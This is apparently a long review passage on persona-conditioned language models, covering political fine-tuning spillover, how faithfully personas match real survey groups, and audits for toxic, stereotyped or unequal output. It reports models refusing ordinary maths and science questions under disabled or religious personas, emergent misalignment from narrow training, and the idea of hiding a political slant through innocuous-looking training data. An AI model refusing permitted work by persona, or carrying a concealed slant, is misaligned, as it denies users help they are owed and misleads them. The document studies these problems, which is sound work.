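A standard ability test would have shown almost none of these changes. The original model solved 94.6% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Every fine-tuned model scored within a percentage point of that, except the one trained on false food advice, which scored 78.4%.

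### A second model and diluted data

The results on Google's Gemma 3 were weaker. The judge's scores for the 12-billion-parameter version shifted by an average of −0.04 for Econ-Right, +0.09 for Econ-Left and −0.06 for Econ-Balanced. Econ-Balanced moved slightly further right than Econ-Right, so these scores are no evidence that Econ-Right's slant caused its shift. But when Gemma had to choose between two answers, Econ-Right moved 18 percentage points to the right and Econ-Balanced only 6.5, so the slant did have some effect.

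Graham and colleagues also mixed the economics data with an equal amount of neutral material, such as programming and how-to questions. This halved Econ-Left's average shift on GPT-4.1 to +0.10, though all ten subjects still shifted. Econ-Right's average shift fell to −0.02, with significant changes only on the environment and science. They suggest that dilution weakens right-leaning training more because that training works against the model's default lean.

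### Why viewpoints spread, and how to limit it

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers everything as that person. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that underlie this behaviour and exist before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the misalignment. Graham and colleagues leave open whether a single inferred identity also explains their political results.

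Some of the change in Econ-Balanced may be general drift, unrelated to the viewpoint. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), researchers pushed models towards 24 traits, such as narcissism and cooperation, one at a time. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target, and some of that change was the same whichever trait the researchers targeted.

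In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to contain the spread. They compared left- and right-trained versions of four small models and looked for individual units whose activity differed. Some units mattered for every political topic and others for only one. Freezing the general units during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average.

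Training more gently may not help either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied models trained to give unsafe advice or to flatter users. If p is how often the behaviour appears on the trained subject and q is how often it appears on another, they found that roughly

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For a given pair of subjects, α and β changed little across most models and training settings. Shorter training or smaller steps reduced q mainly by reducing p, so the model also learned less of what the trainer wanted.

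Choosing which layers to train did change β for unsafe advice. When training on medical questions spread to do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 if only the last three were. If α were −1 in both cases (an invented figure) and p were 84%, q would be 36% in the first case and 26% in the second. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and q was about as high as p. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test political viewpoints, which could behave like unsafe advice or like flattery.

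### What the label leaves out

An operator that lets people select a bias has to name each option, and the obvious name is the subject of the training data. Someone who chose "free-market economics" could also get different answers about prisons, medicine and shopping. People who choose a broad label such as "conservative" probably want the viewpoint to spread, but those who choose a narrow one get changes they did not ask for and may not notice. Someone could also use this effect to hide a political slant in a model by training it on data that looks harmless.

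An operator can look for such changes by asking the model about unrelated subjects before and after training. The operator should also train a control model on balanced answers in the same tone. Without one, an operator who compared Econ-Right only with the original model would have attributed to its slant changes that also appeared in Econ-Balanced.

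## Does a persona answer as the real group does?

A persona can shift a model's answers far to the right without making them match those of real conservatives. Fidelity is how closely a persona's answers match the real group's, in both average and spread. Researchers test it by giving the persona a survey that the group has already answered. They either collect many answers or read off the probability the model gives each option, then compare the resulting distribution with the group's.

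Suppose 60% of a group supports a new tax and 40% opposes it, but the persona supports it every time. The persona would get a perfect score on a test that compares only the most common answers, even though it never expresses the opposing view. This is flattening, which means portraying a group as less varied than it is.

Many studies measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance. It is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, with each change multiplied by the number of steps moved along the answer scale. Here 40% of the answers have to move one step, so the distance is 0.4. Answering by coin flip would give a distance of only 0.1, even though a coin flip uses no information about the group.

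Scoring a persona against individual people can hide the problem. The persona that always supports the tax agrees with 60% of the group. One that supports it at random 60% of the time matches the group's distribution, but agrees with only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of its members on average. Counting correct guesses would therefore give the flattened persona a higher score.

### An early dispute

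The first large test had encouraging results. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to create what they called silicon samples. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory with up to ten facts, such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence about which presidential candidate the person had voted for.

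| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Votes that agreed | Agreement for independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The backstories included the person's party, which made the task easier. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, whose votes are easy to guess. For independents, who lean toward neither party, GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

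In a further test, GPT-3 predicted each participant's answer to one of twelve survey questions from the other eleven. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data. Argyle and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 contained many biases, each tied to a real group, and that researchers could use it to test ideas before paying for a survey. They did not claim that it could reproduce particular individuals.

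Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, were much less impressed. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups. Their score for a question with N options is

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

so a perfect match scores 1, and the persona in the tax example scores 0.6. With no persona, every model was further from the American public as a whole than even the least typical of the 60 groups was.

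"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" also tested models prompted to answer as 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions, using whichever of three kinds of prompt worked best on each question. Most models moved modestly closer to the group's answers, but the groups that a model had represented worst generally remained less well represented than the others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained on human ratings, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any real group of Democrats would give him.

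Both papers tested the largest version of GPT-3, so the choice of model doesn't explain the dispute. Argyle and colleagues supplied a person's party and asked about a vote, which party nearly determines. Santurkar and colleagues supplied one label, asked about hundreds of subjects, and scored the whole distribution of answers. GPT-3 could predict how Republicans vote and still fail to predict how Southerners divide over privacy.

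The flattening seems to have come mostly with later models. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed GPT-3's predictions for four attitude questions in Argyle and colleagues' data and found that they were spread almost as widely as the human answers (a ratio of 0.99). In three datasets with newer models, the ratio was between 0.49 and 0.63.

### What outsiders think a group thinks

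A persona's answers could also vary as much as the real group's but have the wrong content. Web text rarely identifies its author, and passages that mention blind people are often written by sighted people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, suspected that personas therefore resemble outsiders' ideas of a group, a problem they call misportrayal.

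Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities. Members of a group answered questions in their own words, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered as the same groups in mid-2023. The researchers then measured whether each model's text was closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations, using six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

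When asked what it is like to have the identity in America today, the personas were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. Narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, showed no such effect.

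When GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, as if a blind person's views on the subject would depend mainly on their blindness.

The personas also varied less than the people on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't fix this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name typical of the group often brought the answers closer to what members of the group had written, though this was less true of names typical of White people.

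In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure caricature without human answers. They had GPT-4 write as 15 kinds of person on 30 topics, and they defined caricature by two properties. The first is individuation, which means a classifier can tell the persona's text from text the model writes as an unspecified "person". Nearly all the personas met this condition. The second is exaggeration, which means the text is more about the persona than about the topic.

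To measure exaggeration, they built an axis from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. If s is a text's position on the axis,

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s_topic is the position of an unspecified person's text on the topic, and s_persona is the position of the persona's text with no topic. Suppose the topic is computers, s_topic is 0.1, s_persona is 0.5, and the persona's posts about computers average 0.4. The exaggeration is then (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the posts are three quarters of the way from the unspecified person's text about computers to the persona's text with no topic.

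In posts for an online forum, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores, and men and women had the lowest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, presumably because a vague prompt gives the model nothing specific to write about except the persona. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, since the "woman" persona scored low even when it wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner.

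Human judges aren't a reliable substitute for these measurements. In another of Argyle and colleagues' tests, people read lists of words describing each party's supporters and thought that humans had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists humans had actually written. This shows that GPT-3's lists were believable, but inaccurate stereotypes can be believable too. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people cases in which GPT-5.4's personas made different choices depending on their group. Female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic.

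### Do richer biographies help?

The models in those early studies are all obsolete now, but switching to newer ones has not been enough to solve the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, a 2026 evaluation of two ways to draw silicon samples from GPT-5.4, found that samples from both still differed meaningfully from human samples. An obvious remedy is to tell the model more about each person.

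Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this with unusually detailed profiles. They built personas of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 facts about each person, including personal values. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered, as each persona, 15 attitude questions that the real person had also answered.

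Their main calculation splits the variation in answers into the part the profile predicts and the part it doesn't. The table's figures are averages over the questions, with the total variation in the real answers set to 1.

| | Predicted by the profile | Not predicted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Personas with the same profile hardly disagree, while real people with the same profile disagree a great deal. Personas also differ more from one profile to another than people do. The variance predicted from profiles is 2.4 times as large for GPT-5-mini as for humans, and 3.2 times as large for Gemini. For GPT-5-mini, this makes a typical difference between profiles about 1.55 times as large (the square root of 2.4). Personas can therefore understate disagreement within groups while exaggerating differences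 between them, roughly as stereotypes do.

When asked about interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of the personas. But its answers about obedience in children and loyalty to leaders varied more than those of real people.

Running the same persona repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variety of real people's answers. When Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas three times, the answers varied between runs only 12% as much as they do between real people with the same profile.

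Ahn and colleagues found that adding detail to a persona improved a model's predictions, but even the most detailed persona explained little of how people differ. They subtracted the average human answer to each question, so a model could score only by predicting how a person differs from the average. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the remaining variation. Demographic facts raised this to 2.19%, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.44%.

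People's own inconsistency explains only part of the variation that the model misses. In a related dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation was stable, but the model explained only 5.28%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, guessing the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's personas.

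The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. In the repeated survey, the model recovered far more of people's individual views on policies than on other subjects, probably because the records included political information. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, a 2026 study, similarly concludes that personas help when they contain evidence of how people in the target population behave, and that making descriptions longer does not in itself help.

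Demographic facts alone may not help a model answer as a real person does. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two small open-weight models eight facts about each American in the World Values Survey. With these facts, the share of answers that matched the person's own went from 37.0% to 36.6% for one model and from 39.1% to 39.8% for the other. The largest changes were in the smallest groups, where a few people can move the result. This measure counts only correct guesses, so it would miss an improvement in the spread of answers.

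Life stories are a more promising kind of detail for matching a group. *Anamnesis*, an open-source platform from 2026, generates them by having base models answer interview questions. It labels each story with the demographics it implies, then samples stories to match the target population. Ahn and colleagues report that this matches human opinion distributions more closely than standard persona prompts do.

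### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models directly on how groups divide. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 American groups. For each pair, an adapter learns to reduce

loss = Σ h × ln(h / m)

where h is the share of the group that chose an option, m is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all the options. In the tax example, h is 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is zero only when the model also gives 0.6 and 0.4. As the model's probability for the minority answer approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so the model can't afford to ignore the minority.

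On questions from surveys left out of training, Llama 3 70B's answers with the best prompt were an average Wasserstein distance of 0.138 from the real groups' answers, and training reduced this to 0.094. Treating every option as equally likely would give a distance of 0.178. Two samples of real people from the same group are 0.031 apart, so the trained model's distance was still about three times this lower bound. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32–46% across models, but the averages in their main table give 32–40%.

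The improvement also extended to groups outside the training data and to questions from a different survey organisation. For Llama 2 7B, training closed 46.7% of the distance to the floor for the 22 trained groups and 44.7% for unseen age groups. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models to 0.07.

These results cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation that flattening arises partly because cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, rewards likely text. Cross-entropy differs from the loss above only by an amount the model can't change, so it too is lowest when the model reproduces the 60–40 split. Training on human ratings is a likelier cause, since GPT-3's base model kept its spread but text-davinci-003 lost it. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that such training makes output less diverse, but caution that this doesn't prove the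 training caused the flattening in their models.

Fine-tuning can also bring the spread of a model's answers closer to the human spread while making its average answers less accurate. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the average error in its mean answers grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Suh and colleagues trained on group distributions and tested on similar opinion questions, which probably explains their better result.

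### Reconstructing an election

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, the voting study mentioned earlier, used profiles of 3,880 Czechs to reconstruct the 2021 parliamentary election. Each profile included ten facts, such as age, education, district and income, but no party or political opinions. Four OpenAI models estimated the probability that each person had voted and, if so, the probability that they had chosen each party. Someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing the party ANO if they voted added 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 votes to ANO's total. This method avoids one source of flattening because no persona has to pick its most likely party.

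The best models' vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, comparable to good polls before the election. But GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points when asked for the result without any profiles. The election took place well before the models' training data ended, so their training data included the result. A small error in the totals therefore can't show that a model worked out the result from the profiles.

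The researchers accept this and say the profiles are valuable for the detail they add. For example, GPT-4o's predicted support for ANO was strongly negatively correlated with support for the Pirates and Mayors coalition (−0.81), and few voters actually moved between the two. But election coverage also describes that divide. An election held after a model's training data ends is a cleaner test. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, and of the three elections Argyle and colleagues studied, its error in vote share was largest in 2020.

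The method also relies on individual errors cancelling out. Averaging thousands of profiles removes most of the error if it is random and independent across profiles, but if every profile has the same five-point tilt towards one party, the average keeps all five points however many profiles there are.

### How a correct average can wrong a group

Suppose a town wants to know whether its 1,000 pensioners would prefer more buses or cheaper fares. 200 of the 800 drivers (25%) and 160 of the 200 non-drivers (80%) prefer more buses, which is 36% overall. A set of personas that each choose more buses 36% of the time matches this average. But a planner who looks only at the non-driver personas, whose real counterparts depend most on the buses, will find 36% support for more buses instead of the real 80%.

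Wang and colleagues found a case of such erasure. The models' non-binary personas often described the same difficulty, that people ignore their pronouns. The human participants described a more complicated situation, and one used both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues argue that this erasure especially harms groups long portrayed as all alike.

Personas can also encourage essentialism, the belief that an identity determines what a person is like. Naming an identity in a prompt implies that it should change the answer, and it often does. Alexander and colleagues found 506 everyday situations, from ordering lunch to caring for a feverish child, in which GPT-5.4's choices differed significantly by the persona's race, gender or politics. They searched for such cases deliberately, so the number is not an estimate of how common they are. Naming identities is unnecessary when the aim is only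 to collect varied ideas, since Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from personas based on things like pets and favourite meals.

The last problem is that even a perfectly accurate persona would not give the people it represents a say. Wang and colleagues point to a history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Relatives and carers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A persona based mostly on the carers' views would repeat the mistake. But if a persona predicted autistic people's answers correctly, they still could not reject the question, raise a different one, or change their minds after hearing the arguments.

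### When the average is enough

Some uses of personas need only aggregate accuracy. Ahn and colleagues argue that the way a persona is tested should depend on what the study claims. A study that estimates a population's average needs the right average, a study of how opinion divides also needs the right spread, and only a study that makes predictions about particular people needs to get individuals right. Someone drafting a questionnaire may only want to know which questions nearly everyone will answer the same way. Suh and colleagues suggest using their models for pilot tests and for deciding which groups a survey should sample more heavily. The real survey can still correct a persona's errors in these uses.

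This reply holds when the user needs the average and someone has checked the personas against real answers from the same population on similar questions. It fails when the result will guide decisions about a subgroup that nobody checked, or when researchers use the simulated answers to study how opinions relate to one another. The Czech study cites earlier work in which simulated survey answers could match the population's averages, while nearly half of the estimated relationships differed significantly from the human ones and a third had the wrong sign.

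Suchecki and Florès consider it reasonable to use personas to compare broad groups and test questionnaires, but their own figures suggest that personas will often exaggerate the size of a difference between groups even when they get its direction right.

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that used models in place of people and found that 35 had tested nothing beyond the average. In all of their datasets, the average of existing real answers to a question was a better guide than the personas. Personas are most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet, but checking them on those questions requires asking at least some real people.

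## How are persona-conditioned models audited for hostile, stereotyped or unequal output?

A model given a persona can match the survey answers of the persona's group and still insult other groups, fail at tasks it normally manages, or give some users worse help than others. Survey comparisons miss these faults, so auditors test for them separately. In most of these tests, the auditor gives a model the same task many times, changes only the persona or the person the model is writing for, and compares the results.

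### Hostile output

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 90 personas in March 2023. The personas were 69 well-known figures such as politicians, dictators and athletes, 12 ordinary names from six countries, and nine plain descriptions such as "a good person". As each persona, the model wrote about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and races, and completed 2,000 unfinished sentences. This produced just over 500,000 texts.

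The researchers scored the texts with Perspective, a Google service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They also measured how often the model complied with requests for toxic content. The table gives the results for texts about the chosen subjects.

| Persona | Toxicity | Toxic requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
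| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |

Giving the model any persona seems to have made it refuse less often. Even "a normal person", which contains no hostile instruction, nearly tripled the share of toxic requests that the model answered.

Two features of the method raise the toxicity scores. First, most of the prompts asked for "something bad" about the subject. These prompts gave an average toxicity of 0.28 across all personas, compared with 0.17 for a neutral "Say something about". Second, each score is the worst of five attempts. If 10% of a persona's texts are hostile, the worst of five will be hostile 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. The worst score is a sensible measure for a developer who worries about determined users, but it overstates what an ordinary user would see. Comparisons between personas are still fair,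 because the prompts and scoring were the same for all of them.

The score for "a bad person" mostly reflects the model following an instruction to be unpleasant. Differences between demographic groups were much smaller. Male figures averaged 0.26 and female ones 0.22, while Republican politicians averaged 0.27 and Democratic ones 0.25. Toxicity also depended on the target. Texts about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and texts about Africans 0.10. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that human feedback in training made the model less toxic about some groups than others.

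Newer models seem much less prone to open abuse. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with personas that included dishonest and disagreeable ones, and Perspective flagged almost none of their output as toxic. The models were completing encyclopedia sentences and nobody asked them for abuse, so this was not a repeat of the 2023 test. Still, an audit that measured only toxicity would now pass nearly any persona on models like these. The more useful tests look for differences that a reader of a single answer would not notice.

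### Unequal ability

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a persona changes how well a model reasons. GPT-3.5 was given 19 personas that differed by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. Under each persona, it answered questions from 24 datasets, on subjects from college physics to law and programming. The results are averages over nine runs, three with each of three wordings of the persona instruction. The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

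The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower than the able-bodied one on average, and lower on 23 of the 24 datasets. The religious persona scored 69% below the human baseline on college chemistry. The same model's response to a direct question was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

Some of the lost points came from refusals, such as the reply that a physically disabled person could not do calculations. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for personas based on race, gender or politics. The rest were wrong answers in normal-looking replies, which a user could notice only by already knowing the right answer. To isolate these errors, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that neither refused. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% below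 the Obama supporter persona.

Telling the model not to refuse or not to stereotype made little difference. Adding relevant expertise to the persona helped, for example changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. This only works if the operator knows in advance what users will ask.

Gupta and colleagues report that the bias affected 80% of personas in GPT-3.5 and 42% in GPT-4 Turbo. A persona counts as affected if its score fell significantly on at least one of 24 datasets, which can easily happen by chance. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop and the comparisons were independent, 46% of unaffected personas would be counted as affected (1 − 0.975²⁴). The real rate may be lower, depending on how the researchers compared their confidence intervals. Chance can't explain the disabled persona's results, but the 42%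 for GPT-4 Turbo means little without the size of the drops.

The closest test on newer models found almost no gaps. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US university entrance exam. Each model answered as 15 personas of low, middle or high socioeconomic status. GPT-5 and Gemini got every question right as every persona. Claude scored 95.0% as the poorest group and 91.1% as the richest, a difference of about one question. A larger run with 45 personas and 54 questions confirmed that the poorer personas did better, the reverse of the pattern among real students.

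Suresh counts the perfect scores as a failure because a simulation of struggling students should include some wrong answers. An auditor worried about unequal service would welcome the same scores. The two aims conflict, so an operator has to decide whether a persona should imitate a group's abilities or only its views and manner.

The SAT result is limited evidence of progress, because a test on which every persona scores 100% can't reveal differences that might appear on harder questions. Suresh also didn't test disability or religion, where Gupta and colleagues found the largest gaps.

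*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) gives some further support from a test of cultural knowledge under ten personas. The strongest models' scores differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between personas. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points under every persona, so most of its gain came from having a persona at all rather than from which one it was given. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found the opposite effect on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where even expert personas lowered scores in all four subject areas.

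The ranking of personas can also depend on the prompt. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on five small open-weight models in 48 settings, each a different combination of persona wording, question format and temperature. The best and worst personas differed between a stable setting and an unstable one. Of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only about 47% correctly in all 48, even with the most consistent model, Qwen2.5 14B. If an audit uses only one prompt, a finding such as the Hispanic persona being worst at mathematics may be an artifact of that prompt. Larger models were generally steadier, but the study tested none above 14 billion parameters.

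### Stereotypes and the gap between groups

Some developers might hope to reduce hostile or biased output by telling a model to be kind and honest, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it. Feng and colleagues tested this approach with 12 personas, each high or low on one of six personality traits, including agreeableness and honesty.

One of their tests was BBQ, a set of questions that tempt a model to guess from a stereotype. A question might describe a pensioner and a student outside a bank and ask which of them forgot a password. Feng and colleagues used only questions where the text doesn't give the answer, so "unknown" is always correct. The score is

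bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of errors − 1)

and runs from −1 to 1, usually multiplied by 100. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 15 of its 20 errors follow the stereotype. The score is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, or 10 points. This is the same as subtracting the 5 other errors from the 15 stereotyped ones and dividing by 100. A model that made 40 errors, 20 in each direction, would score zero, so an auditor should report accuracy as well.

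With no persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70 on physical appearance and 46.7 on socioeconomic status. Developers seem to have trained away the stereotypes that people test for most. The personas mostly left the remaining bias in place or increased it. Under the low-honesty persona, Llama scored 100 on both appearance and socioeconomic status. These scores are rough, though. The single-category scores that Feng and colleagues quote are all consistent with about 30 questions per category, in which case one answer would move a score by more than 3 points.

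To study longer text, the researchers had the models complete sentences from BOLD, the Wikipedia-based test that OpinionGPT's makers also used. They scored each completion's sentiment from −1 to 1 and averaged the scores for each group described. The between-group gap is then

gap = average of |μᵢ − μⱼ| over all pairs of groups

where μᵢ is the average sentiment of texts about group i.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tone of a model's texts averages 0.10 for group A, 0.30 for group B and 0.40 for group C. The differences between pairs of groups are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, so the average gap is 0.20. A kinder persona adds 0.25 to every score, which raises the averages to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65. The gap is still 0.20, and the model still writes least warmly about group A. An audit that measured only overall tone would show a large improvement, because the overall average rises from 0.27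 to 0.52.

In the experiment, personas often changed the tone, but in most of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject area, the change in the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions went in both directions. GPT-4o-mini with an agreeable persona had a racial gap 0.11 smaller than usual, while Llama with a disagreeable persona had a gender gap 0.28 larger.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that personas redistribute bias is stronger than these results support. With 144 intervals at the 95% level, about seven would exclude zero even if personas had no effect. The results better support the simpler claim that kind personas don't reliably make a model fairer.

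A word-association test gave a similar result. With no persona, the three models matched groups to stereotyped words almost every time, scoring between 0.93 and 1.00 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and adding a persona rarely changed this. Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce bias more than a persona does. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning cut an implicit-bias score from 0.413 to 0.130 for GPT and by 0.408 for Claude, but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama.

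All of Feng and colleagues' personas are personality types, so their results may not apply to a persona such as "a conservative" or "a German woman". They point out that a persona with a social identity could affect a model's associations differently.

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 workplace texts, such as lesson plans, as men or women in 50 Indian occupations, with and without a personality trait. Without a trait, five of the six models used more male-stereotyped language in Hindi than in English. Adding a trait shifted the English texts more than the Hindi ones, so an audit in one language is a poor guide to another. The study scored each text by how closely its language resembled a list of words associated with men or women. A text that portrays a woman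 as ambitious therefore counts as more male-stereotyped, although it contradicts the stereotype of women.

### Messages for different audiences

The demographic group can also be the audience. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages to American men and women of different ages, promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy. The main test used 440 messages per model, each with a theme and a region.

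Islam's persuasion index adds three parts:

index = (H − L)/(H + L) + (C − D)/(C + D) + 0.1 × N

H and L count verbs that suggest high and low agency, meaning how much control the text gives its subject. C counts words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", D counts hedges such as "might", and N counts commands. A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, one "will", one "might" and two commands scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

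| Model | Index, to men | Index, to women | Certainty, to men | Certainty, to women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.14 | −0.26 |

Messages to men scored higher on the index for all three models, though Mistral's gap was not statistically significant. The models hedged more when they wrote to women. This gap in certainty was significant for all three and is the clearest finding.

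The index itself is less reliable. The paper's averages for the three parts don't add up to its averages for the whole, probably because the agency score is undefined for a message with none of the listed verbs. The words highlighted in the paper's examples include "storms" and "trips" used as nouns, so the verb count may include nouns. The index describes wording and, as Islam acknowledges, doesn't measure whether anyone was persuaded.

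Gaps between age groups on the index varied by model. In a smaller test without themes or regions, words such as "kind" and "caring" were much more common in messages to people over 65 than in messages to younger people. The odds of such a word were about six times as high with GPT-4o and Llama, and more than three times as high with Mistral. But each model wrote only four messages to older people in that test, so these ratios could easily change with more data.

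Islam asked the models to tailor their messages, so differences between the messages are not automatically faults. They are still a concern because the models had little information about the readers beyond gender, age and region, and could tailor the text only by generalising about those groups.

Differences in the quality of help are harder to defend. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) added users' backgrounds to programming requests. The models mentioned these irrelevant details in their reasoning and answers. Their code was harder to maintain than code written for a neutral request, especially when the user was a junior programmer, Brazilian or Spanish. Someone who only checked that the program ran would miss this difference.

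*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for their users. All nine models completed less of their tasks with requests from four kinds of user than with the original requests. Of the four groups, experts had the highest completion under every model, 10 to 13 percentage points above the lowest group. Satisfaction was lowest for older users under seven of the nine models. The cause may lie in how people ask, since an agent that can handle only well-specified requests will serve experts best even if it has no stereotypes.

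### What agents choose to do

Alexander and colleagues found their 506 everyday cases by going through the activities in the American Time Use Survey, an official record of how Americans spend their days. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as completing the census online or on paper. Twenty personas from each group then chose one. Two researchers removed situations whose wording revealed the attribute being tested.

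The measure takes the share of each group that chose an option and subtracts the lowest share from the highest. In the census case, 5 of the 20 very conservative personas (25%) chose the online form, while all the personas in the other four ideological groups did, so the difference is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75.

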